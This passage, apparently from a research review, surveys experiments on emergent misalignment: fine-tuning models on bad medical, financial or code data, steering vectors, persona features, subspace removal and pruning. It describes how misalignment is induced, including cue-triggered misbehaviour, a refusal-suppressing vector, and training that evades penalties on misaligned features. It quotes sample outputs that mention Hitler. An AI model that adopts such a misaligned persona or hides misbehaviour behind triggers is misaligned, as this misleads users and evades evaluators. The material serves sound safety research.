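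Tests of stability can also depend on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe advice seemed to make the model resistant to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the risky advice misaligned the model again. This is less of a worry for the KL experiment, because it used parallel examples and continued training on the same medical data.

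### Why a condition might be costly

In the discussion below the post, Turner suggested why the broad solution fits even the medical data better. A narrow policy needs a gate that applies the trained behaviour only if the question is medical. When the gate misses a medical question, the model gives the training answer a very low probability. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so each miss adds a lot to the loss.

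Suppose a broad policy gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on every medical question, so its average loss is 0.11. A gated policy gives the answer a probability of 0.95 when its gate opens, but the gate stays shut on 5% of the questions, and there the probability is only 0.001. The average probability is almost the same for both policies. But the gated policy's average loss is 0.39, nearly four times as high, and most of that loss comes from the questions where the gate stays shut.

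A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that a gate limiting bad advice to those questions could open whenever there was doubt. This would not hurt performance on medical training data, and it would not lead a model to say it would invite Hitler to dinner. Someone replied in the thread that the problem is confidence, not frequent misfires. If a narrow model is only 95% sure that a question about jaw pain is medical rather than dental, it has to hedge, while a broad model can give bad advice with full confidence.

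Hedging raises the loss much less than missing a question does. Suppose the training answer has a probability of 0.9 in bad-advice mode and 0.01 in good-advice mode. A model that is 95% sure a question is medical has a loss of 0.16 instead of 0.11, and for a model that is 99.9% sure, the extra loss is only about 0.001. Most medical questions are clearly medical, so the gate's disadvantage may be slight by the end of training. It could still decide which solution the model learns, because having a gate doesn't lower the loss on a purely medical dataset. The reply presented the idea as a hypothesis and suggested checking whether a model's confidence in bad advice varies with how medical a question seems.

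The commenter who raised the objection also offered a more general explanation, which would apply even if the finished gate worked correctly. Training finds a good version of a simple policy quickly because there is less to learn, whereas a conditional policy performs badly for longer, while its gate is still crude. This seems more plausible for a model that already recognises medical questions well, although the post includes no test of it.

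All these explanations assume that the model already has one direction that produces bad behaviour on many subjects. Another commenter compared this to a child who learns to punch doctors and then also kicks cats and tramples flowers, and asked why the model links these behaviours. The post doesn't answer that question. According to the shared-representation account, the link comes from features the model learned from human text. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona subspace throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%.

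### One vector is enough

Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, found that a single training example can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and steering vectors of 5,120 numbers. Gradient descent adjusted each vector to make the model more likely to answer one harmless request for a web server with one piece of harmful code. The vectors also changed the model's answers to the eight open-ended questions from the insecure-code experiment. With a vector trained on code that gives an attacker control of the server, 17 of 100 answers about dinner guests mentioned Hitler, compared with none without steering.

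Dunefsky also had to add a vector that suppressed refusals, though that vector alone produced no mentions of Hitler. The target code was more blatantly malicious than the original insecure code, and subtler examples did not seem to work. At low strength, the attack vector mostly produced general misalignment, such as plans to suppress dissent. At high strength, the answers turned to code and hacking, the subject the vector was trained on. So here too, the broad effect needed a smaller change than the narrow one.

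The influence kernel helps explain why such a small intervention has such broad effects. A steering vector doesn't depend on a layer's incoming activity, so the part of the kernel that measures similarity of activity is always 1. Differences between medical and other text at that layer therefore can't confine the change to medical text, and steering-vector experiments favour broad solutions from the start. One participant in the discussion of Dunefsky's post made the related point that a single vector, unlike fine-tuning, can't memorise its examples.

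But a fixed vector can still have conditional effects, as the narrow steering vector in the KL experiment did. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to make Google's Gemma 3 12B choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They applied the vector to every prompt, yet the model chose correctly almost every time on new prompts of the same kind. Preliminary evidence pointed to attention, the mechanism that retrieves information from earlier words. The vector seems to change which information attention responds to, and that information is present only when the trigger is. A narrow medical vector may also rely on conditions already built into the later layers. Such directions are probably rarer than ones that simply make advice worse.

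A rank-1 adapter's effect can depend on the input. The adapter adds a fixed direction B to a layer's output, scaled by A·a, where a is the incoming activation vector. Training could make A·a large for medical text and close to zero elsewhere. The KL experiment produced a narrow rank-1 adapter, so an adequate narrow solution exists even at this size, but without the KL penalty gradient descent still found the broad one.

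Larger adapters may also learn something close to a single vector. Wang and colleagues found that what trained rank-64 adapters added to the activations lay along nearly the same line for a training example and for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. These adapters were trained on tasks involving risk preferences, disguised cities and hidden functions, not emergent misalignment. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained vectors improved mathematical reasoning about as much as full fine-tuning in most of its tests. Its working assumption is that a vector can only amplify features the model already has, which would explain why such small changes are enough.

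Adapters and vectors match less closely for emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) trained single-layer adapters on insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The misalignment was strong at layers 21 and 41, moderate at layer 31 and almost absent at layer 51. They then extracted a vector from each adapter and added it to the original model. They had to multiply the vectors by 20 to 150 to reach similar levels of misalignment, and the answers were less coherent than the adapters'. They concluded that one vector captures only part of the change, but they had computed each vector by averaging an adapter's effects instead of training it directly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) constructed vectors from a narrow task in another way and got harmful answers that were more coherent than those from fine-tuning.

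The adapter's location also matters in Turner and Soligo's model. Soligo reported in the comments that single-layer adapters work best in the central layers. At layers 29 to 31 of 48, an adapter can learn a narrow solution without a penalty, but the model then gives little bad medical advice. In later layers, single-layer rank-1 adapters stop working. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training only the last layers limits spillover, but it also suggests that late layers seem safer partly because the model learns less when they are trained.

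These results rule out the claim that spillover requires a coordinated change of all parameters, because a steering vector leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. A defender of the update-rule account can reply that training the vector still used backpropagation, which relies on information from later layers that a local rule lacks. Coordination might therefore be necessary for finding the broad solution but not for storing it. Testing this would require a search method that doesn't use gradients, such as evolution strategies.

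### Fewer parameters, more spillover

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that smaller adapters caused more spillover when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. If spillover came from the number of parameters that change, smaller adapters should have caused less.

| What training could change | Misaligned answers to general questions |
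|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| All parameters | about 0.3% |

The model wrote insecure code more often at rank 64 than at rank 1, so a failure to learn does not explain the fall. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens the existing persona, which helps somewhat. They suggest that when all parameters are available, the model can build the separate mechanism and write insecure code without relying on the persona.

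One experiment pushed the activations towards a persona direction and measured how the training loss changed. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so the push lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, so the push had almost no effect. But the starting slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the initial benefit did not depend on the security holes.

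The pattern has limits. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Even full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model misaligned about 22% of the time, and OpenAI found that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome depends on how close the narrow task is to general misalignment, as well as on how much the training method can change the model. On this view, how easy the broad solution is to learn depends partly on which other solutions the model could learn.

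### Two meanings of cheap

A broad solution could be easy for any learner to find, because it fits the data well and needs only a small change. The strong shared-representation account requires this to be true. But the change might be small only by gradient descent's measure of size, in which case a different update rule could make the narrow solution easier to find.

Gradient descent measures a change by its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. For a small step of a given length, the direction of the negative gradient lowers the loss the most. In the earlier three-feature example, the medical input activates the persona feature at 3 and the medicine feature at 1. Raising the trained output by 1 therefore takes a change of ⅓ in the persona weight or 1 in the medicine weight, so the narrow change, to the medicine weight, is three times as long as the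 broad one. Suppose another learner multiplied the length of any change in the persona weight by four, perhaps because so much other behaviour depends on that weight. The broad change would then have a length of 4/3 and the narrow one a length of 1, so the narrow solution would be the shorter change.

An adapter's parameter size can depend on how the same effect is divided between its matrices A and B. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the adapter's effect unchanged but usually changes the norm of its parameters. The efficiency measurements show that the broad solution is small by one reasonable measure, but not that it would be small for every learner.

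Turner and colleagues found that the broad solution had about twice the narrow solution's KL divergence from the original model, on both general and medical questions. The difference on general questions is expected, because the narrow run penalised change there. On medical questions, part of the difference may come from the broad solution's better fit. Still, the broad solution combines a small change in parameters with a large change in behaviour. Measuring the size of each training step by how much it changes the model's answers across all topics would therefore count against the broad solution.

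In effect, the KL penalty gives gradient descent that other measure. The original model, the medical data and the use of backpropagation stayed the same, but the result changed from broad to narrow. However, the penalty needed thousands of questions from other domains. An update rule that uses only the medical examples would need another way to account for changes elsewhere, such as a built-in resistance to changing connections that many behaviours share.

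Drake and Eberstadt tried a different penalty, on the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original parameters. If the broad solution were the smallest change, the penalty should have favoured it. In full fine-tuning on insecure code, general misalignment stayed at about 1% or less at every penalty strength. But at the strongest setting, the model also stopped writing insecure code, so that run is weak evidence about which solution requires a smaller change when a model does learn the task.

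The noise test better supports the idea that the broad solution is easy to learn for many kinds of learner. A solution that still works after random changes to its parameters occupies a larger region of good settings, and a learner that makes imprecise updates or searches by trial and error is more likely to reach and stay in a large region. This advantage does not require exact gradients, but it does depend on which random changes the learner makes, because noise that was weaker in some connections than in others could favour a different solution.

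## Removing or adding the shared representation

Several teams have looked inside models for the shared feature that the broad solution seems to rely on, then removed or added it while keeping gradient descent as the update rule.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did the research behind OpenAI's claim about a "misaligned persona". They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few components from a long list. Each component, or feature, has its own direction, and people can often work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most. This autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on a sample of the model's original training text.

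The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They measured how much each feature's average activity rose on 44 test questions and selected 1,000 whose activity rose strongly. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The most powerful of the ten features, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The suppression is more informative because the team had picked the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment, and a feature that can cause a behaviour in one model doesn't necessarily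 sustain it in another.

Several of the other features involve sarcasm, satire or fiction. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while a satire feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviours matched that of any single feature. GPT-4o therefore seems to have several related bad characters, which narrow training strengthens in different proportions.

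The toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced the same model's misalignment to 0.5%. The effect of health advice on misalignment caused by code is consistent with a representation that both subjects share.

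*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found a similar pattern outside GPT-4o.

In this 2026 paper, fine-tuning induced misalignment in four models, at rates between about 17% and 35%. Only 7% to 27% of the autoencoder features changed at all, and those related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play increased in every model.

Steering a finished model shows that a persona feature can control misaligned behaviour. But to test whether narrow training has to use that feature, researchers must interfere with it while the model is learning.

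### A persona subspace from the untouched model

Nadaf looked for a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any narrow training. The model first answered a question under a neutral instruction. It then read that answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations over its words reflects the description of the writer.

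Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sport and code. Each question gave one difference vector at each of 24 layers, for a total of 288 per subject. The four directions that best summarised these vectors became that subject's persona subspace.

Two four-dimensional subspaces have four angles between them, θ₁ to θ₄, and their overlap is

overlap = ¼ (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄)

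The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, so the persona subspaces overlap 657 times as much as random ones would.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because any consistent change of instruction seems to leave a similar trace in all four subjects. Nadaf also built subspaces from instructions about writing style, which overlapped by 0.801 across subjects, and from instructions about topic, which overlapped by 0.455. Even the topic subspaces overlapped about 580 times as much as expected by chance. A better reason to treat the persona subspace as separate is that about 82% of its shared part lies outside the shared style subspace, and about 90% lies outside the topic one.

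### Removing and injecting the subspace

For the main experiment, Nadaf trained the model on risky financial advice and removed a version of the persona subspace from the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace at one layer, and h is the activation vector there, the removal replaces h with

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Nadaf removed the persona subspace at every word and every training step, then switched the removal off and tested the model on 83 questions. The model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after ordinary training, 0.0% after training without the persona subspace, and 27.5% after training without a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the persona subspace also cut misalignment from 25.9% to 0.0% when the model was trained on extreme-sports advice. A second pass through the financial data brought back almost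 no misalignment. Nadaf cites two earlier studies in which training eventually got around a softer penalty on misaligned features, so complete removal may be harder to evade.

In the reverse experiment, Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the untouched model as it answered questions. A dose of 0.1, meaning 10% of the typical length of the activation vector, had no effect. Misalignment was 5.6% at a dose of 0.2 and 45.4% at 0.3, with 98% of answers still coherent. A random direction produced no misalignment at any of these doses. At 0.5, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent.

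This shows that the direction can cause misalignment. But the direction came from telling the model that the writer was reckless, so it is not very surprising that adding it at high strength makes the model write recklessly. Drake and Eberstadt got a much weaker effect when they took a persona direction from one fine-tuned Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its original training. About 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for random directions.

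Removal also works less well after training. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers, misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Drake and Eberstadt reduced the rate from 21.4% to 9.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, using a direction taken from that model's own misaligned answers. Removing the direction found with insecure code did not help. So after training, much of the misbehaviour doesn't depend on the directions these researchers found, or at least survives their way of removing them.

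### Did the model learn the narrow task?

Nadaf had decided in advance that removing the subspace should change the narrow behaviour by no more than 5 percentage points. Instead, the share of answers showing that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The fall in broad misalignment therefore can't by itself show that the subspace links one subject to others.

This is harder to interpret because Nadaf scored the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as the broad misalignment, with a different cut-off. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will therefore make bad financial advice seem to disappear. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behaviour completely under the same removal, but a high alignment score counts as success there, so the result doesn't rule out this problem. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have taken away the model's ability to represent a bad character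 at all.

The random control also has a weakness, because a random subspace carries very little of the model's activity, much less than the persona subspace does. A fairer control, which Nadaf did not run, would remove a subspace that carries as much activity as the persona subspace but is unrelated to persona. All these results also come from one author's work on a single 14-billion-parameter model.

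### Steering away from the persona

Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from its persona direction during training can make misalignment worse. They trained all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting the direction from its activations. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave 15.5 to 19.4%.

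Their explanation is that the subtraction makes bad advice harder to produce, so training compensates by strengthening the persona. The same idea could explain Nadaf's result. Suppose a model's recklessness is the sum of what the persona subspace contributes and what training adds elsewhere. Say the subspace contributes −3 in the untouched model, where negative values mean caution, and the bad answers require a total of 2.

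| During training | Subspace contributes | Training must add | Total in a normal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Subspace removed | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Steering away by 4 | −7 | 9 | 6 |

In this example, the model trained without the subspace learns to give bad advice, but it looks careful in the test because the cautious contribution has come back. Steering away has the opposite effect, because training adds more than is needed once the steering stops.

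This is only a possibility, but it would be easy to check by testing Nadaf's model with the subspace still removed. If it is correct, bad financial advice would reappear. Nadaf repeated the training after excluding the part of the subspace that overlapped with the model's general assistant direction, and misalignment stayed at 0.0%. That makes a general disturbance of assistant behaviour a less likely explanation, but what remained of the subspace could still separate cautious from reckless writers.

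### Activations and gradients

Removing a subspace from the activations also changes the update. Backpropagation sends the error backwards through the same calculation, so if g is the gradient arriving at h′, the gradient passed to earlier layers is

g − QQᵀg

The earlier layers receive no signal through the removed directions. In the three-feature example, removing the persona changes the medical input from (3, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Gradient descent then changes only the medicine weight, as the "topic connections only" rule did with the persona still present, and the spillover share is 0 in both cases. An experiment that removes activations therefore still uses gradient descent, but it changes both parts of the influence kernel. An experiment could separate the two parts by leaving the activations alone and blocking only the gradient that passes back through the subspace.

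Nadaf tried a related intervention on the weights, training adapters only on the matrices whose outputs each layer adds to the activations. At each step, Nadaf removed the part of the weight gradient that would write into the persona subspace. Misalignment was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it, and the narrow behaviour was also about the same, at 0.819 and 0.801.

Weight updates may still matter, because the filter blocked only direct writing into the subspace. An early layer can still write a pattern outside the subspace that a later layer converts into persona activity. Nadaf reports that the blocked directions had roughly chance overlap with the weight directions that produce misalignment. Blocking the indirect routes as well would require knowing how persona activity depends on every weight. If u is a persona direction, its activity is r = h·u, and the relevant weight direction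 is the gradient of r with respect to the parameters. Computing this gradient takes one backward pass per question, but Nadaf did not build this version of the filter.

Two other results show that the choice of weight directions matters. Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient that writes into the persona subspace, which covers at most 12 of 5,120 directions. Misalignment still reached 11.5%, though the narrow behaviour fell to 0.507. Nadaf also found eight directions along which the weights of three already misaligned models had changed, and stopped a new model from writing along them. Misalignment fell slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became worse at portraying a bad character on request.

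### Removal that left the narrow task intact

Drake and Eberstadt ran a cleaner test. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, using a rank-32 adapter, and removed a single persona direction from the model's later layers throughout training. When they tested the model without this removal, 1.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% after training with a random direction removed. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, not far below the 10.4% for the random control.

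Spillover fell by about two-thirds while most of the narrow behaviour survived. But the difference between the persona and random controls is only about 22 answers out of 800, from one training run each. Both controls also wrote much less insecure code than the 27.8% Drake and Eberstadt report for ordinary training, so removing any direction may have weakened the narrow learning somewhat. They do cite earlier work on a Qwen coding model in which a similar method cut misalignment about tenfold.

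Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed weights instead of activations. They estimated how much each weight W helps a model produce a bad answer from the score

W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on that answer. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus this amount, so a strongly negative score means that the bad answer would become less likely without the weight.

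The team first fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice and had it answer 1,000 further questions on the same subject. They used those answers to score the importance of the weights. Then they went back to the original model and set the most important weights to zero, at most about one in 10,000, leaving any that ordinary tasks needed. They fine-tuned this altered model on the same 5,000 examples.

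The pruned models gave fewer misaligned answers outside the training subject, in all three models and all three subjects tested. A separate judge found almost no difference between pruned and unpruned models in how strongly their answers on the training subject showed the bad behaviour. Zeroing the same number of random weights of similar size did not reduce misalignment. Pruning the weights found with one subject often reduced the spillover from training on another, as one would expect if the subjects share part of a mechanism.

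This is better evidence than Nadaf's removal experiment that spillover can be separated from the narrow lesson. The team restored nothing before testing, so a returning cautious signal can't explain the result. The result also counts against the strong update-rule account, because gradient descent could still change billions of other weights.

The team chose the number of weights to remove that gave the lowest misalignment on the same subject, so the results probably exaggerate the benefit within a subject more than across subjects. The team also didn't show that the weights carry a persona. It identified them using gradients from a misaligned model's answers, so they may just be the weights most useful to gradient descent, and another update rule might rely on different ones.

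Orgad and colleagues mainly study a different kind of harm, complying with harmful requests. Removing the weights that support compliance with malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so harmful compliance has a shared mechanism of its own. But removing those weights before narrow training only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, which is consistent with the results for the jailbroken models in the insecure-code experiment.

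### Spreading bad data over four subjects

Nadaf's other test changes the training data instead of the representation. Each model trained on about 230,000 tokens (word fragments) of bad answers, either all on one subject or split equally among code, medicine, finance and sport. If the shared-representation account is right, the mixture should cause more spillover.

The main measure was the log-probability of fixed misaligned answers to unrelated questions, in nats. A rise of 1 nat makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely. Training on the mixture raised this measure by 128.2 nats, compared with 112 to 121 for the single-subject models. Nadaf also made two comparison models, one by adding together the weight changes from four adapters, each trained on a quarter of the data, and one trained on a mixture of harmless answers.

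| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the bad mixture | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four adapters added together | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained on the harmless mixture | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

On the first column, which Nadaf chose in advance, the bad mixture is 12.6 nats ahead of the added adapters. On the full measure, which also accounts for aligned answers, it is 9.2 nats behind them. The bad mixture is ahead of the harmless mixture by 13.0 nats on the first column and 6.3 nats on the full measure. Nadaf could not explain why every kind of training made the aligned answers more likely.

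The sign reversal matters because a model's choice depends on how likely good answers are as well as bad ones. But neither column closely matches behaviour. On the full measure, the harmless mixture produced most of the rise that the bad mixture did, yet only 1.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 26.9% for the bad mixture.

Spreading bad data across subjects did not appear to dilute its effect in the judged answers. The single-subject models averaged 15.4% misaligned answers, compared with 26.9% when the data was spread, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.15). Misalignment also did not simply rise with the number of subjects, since a mixture of only code and financial advice reached 41.0%.

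## Predicting spillover from the model before fine-tuning

If spillover depends on features the model already has, the original model's activations should help predict which questions will bring out misaligned answers after narrow training. Several groups have tested this by comparing how the original model represents the training prompts and the test questions.

### Distance from the training data

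The team behind *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They kept the 822 that a small model, instructed to be evil, had answered harmfully. The original model then read these prompts and the training prompts, and the team recorded the activation vector a at the last token of each prompt. They averaged the training vectors into a single centre, c, and calculated

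distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

Next, the team fine-tuned six models on four datasets (insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice), testing 12 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5.4 scored each fine-tuned model's answers to the 822 prompts for evil, from 0 to 100. The team sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and compared each group's distance with its average score. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73, so misalignment usually weakened with distance from the training data.

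The team scored the original models' answers to the same prompts to check whether any model would answer the prompts near the training data badly. For those answers, the correlation was only −0.07.

The influence kernel may explain why such a simple measure works. In the three-feature example, the medical input (3, 1, 0) and the code input (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, so their distance is 0.1. The spillover share under plain gradient descent is also 0.9, because in a single layer the share equals the cosine whenever the two inputs have the same length. In a deep network, the distance measures only how similar the activity is at one layer, so it probably tracks the spillover share less closely.

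Individual prompts are also less predictable than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because averaging over 20 prompts removes most of the random variation. If that variation were independent across prompts and the relationship were linear, the correlation for single prompts would be only about −0.2. The team also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though the pattern appeared at many layers.

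Another problem with the three advice datasets is that open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the advice data and also leave more room for a harmful answer. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a language model rate how much room prompts left for a coherent misaligned answer, and found more misalignment on prompts with higher ratings. Comparing the original model's answers doesn't remove this problem, because a well-behaved model may answer well even when a prompt leaves room for a harmful answer. The results for insecure code are more convincing. Openness was not strongly related to distance there, but the correlation still ranged from −0.64 to −0.86 in four models tested on all 2,000 prompts.

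### Predicting the change itself

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether fine-tuning has similar effects on prompts that the original model represents similarly. For each test prompt, it measured how much of the original model's activation lay along the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. After fine-tuning, it measured how well the changes on the training prompts accounted for the change on the test prompt.

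Halfway through the 64-layer Qwen models, the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the activation changes were, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. At the final layer, the overlap explained only 26%. The overall pattern is close to what the kernel predicts, but it doesn't show that changes in behaviour follow the same pattern.

For behaviour, the team used the original activations to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answer to each question would be. The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation between questions. Activations from the pretrained model did about as well, at 27% to 48%, which suggests that much of the relevant structure exists before a model is trained as an assistant.

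This is a weaker forecast than the distance measure, because the team had to fit the prediction to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. It shows that the original activations contain relevant information, but it gives no way to use it without fine-tuning the model first. Models also seem to give harmful answers to some questions whatever the narrow training. On the larger question sets, the pretrained model's scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the fine-tuned models.

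### Task and format

Askin and colleagues found that task matters more than topic in making two prompts similar to a model. They wrote bad answers for three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Then they fine-tuned a separate model on each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12.

Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. When tutoring in other subjects, a model trained on bad tutoring in one subject was more misaligned than a model trained on bad critiques. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling the user directly what to do.

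Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained from scratch on sequences of invented symbols. A domain determined which symbols tended to follow one another, and a task determined which symbol to give as the answer. Each task had two valid answers, such as the last item or the first. They labelled one kind of answer "aligned" and trained the networks to give it in every domain and task. They then trained the networks on the other kind for only ten steps, in a single domain and task.

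In one such experiment, the "misaligned" answer became 84 to 93 percentage points more common on the trained task in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. It became 59 to 78 points more common on a task with a similar selection rule, and hardly more common on another task.

Neither kind of answer is harmful, and the data contain no human characters, so broad spillover does not require a persona. The earlier training may still have created a shared mechanism for switching between the two kinds of answer. Adding a single direction to the activations of an "aligned" network cut its aligned answers from 96% to 23%, so a direction can control behaviour across many tasks without representing a character.

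Across six tasks, the new answer also spread further across domains when the original network had performed the task more accurately before the narrow training. For a hard task, the spread also depended on the original training data, rising from about 7% to 15% as the share of "misaligned" answers in those data rose from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

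Prompt format matters in large models too. *Not Magical* rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a false rule about blood donation, for example, appeared in a function instead of a reply to a user. It also rewrote a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, as code, and insecure code as advice. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The paper concludes that data in the form of advice misaligns models more because it resembles the test questions.

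But changing the format may also change what an answer implies about its author. A false medical rule in a function could be an honest mistake, while the same rule in a reply to someone asking for help looks reckless. The experiment shows that the effect depends on more than the facts in the data, but it doesn't fully separate the influence of format from that of the author's implied character.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, changed the format of the test instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when an instruction asked for the answer inside a code template.

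Topic can have the same effect if it distinguishes the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and never to one bored on a road trip. As in the original team's trigger experiment, the harmless examples taught the model to limit its misbehaviour to prompts with the cue. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and found significant misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts. This misalignment had not shown up in the original experiment's teaching control.

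### One misalignment direction or several

Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets converge on nearly the same internal direction. Such a direction is the average of a model's activations over misaligned answers minus the average over aligned ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports high similarity between directions from advice or chat data, but much lower similarity when code data is involved.

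| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | +0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

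The team then removed directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. Without a random direction for comparison, it's hard to say whether the code direction had been suppressing misaligned answers or whether removing it disrupted the medical model in some other way. Either way, the code direction was not a shared cause of misalignment that could be removed to correct both models.

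Much of the evidence for a common core comes from advice data, where there is no disagreement. Nadaf compared how three kinds of bad advice shifted Qwen's activations and found an average similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for comparable random adapters.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found shared components as well as shared directions. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words, in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on medical, financial or sports advice, three of the five heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction were the same in every case. Restoring the original outputs of the top five heads cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. In the medical model, misalignment fell less, from 38.9% to 22.9%,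 and restoring the outputs of random heads instead reduced it to 33.5%. The test used only nine questions, and the misalignment directions all came from answers written by the medical model.

Nadaf's persona subspace includes code. The core shared by all four subjects captured 89% of the code subspace, close to the 94% for sport. But Nadaf obtained the subspace by telling the model, before any fine-tuning, that a writer was reckless or careful. The overlap shows that the model represents reckless programmers and reckless advisers in similar ways, but training on insecure code may not use that representation. When Nadaf trained on two subjects together, finance and sport reinforced each other, while the two pairs that included code showed no such interaction.

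The results conflict on whether insecure code and bad advice misalign the same model through the same features. OpenAI's results for GPT-4o suggest they do, at least partly, since the toxic persona feature was active after training on either, and training on good health advice repaired a model trained on insecure code. The Olmo results suggest they don't.

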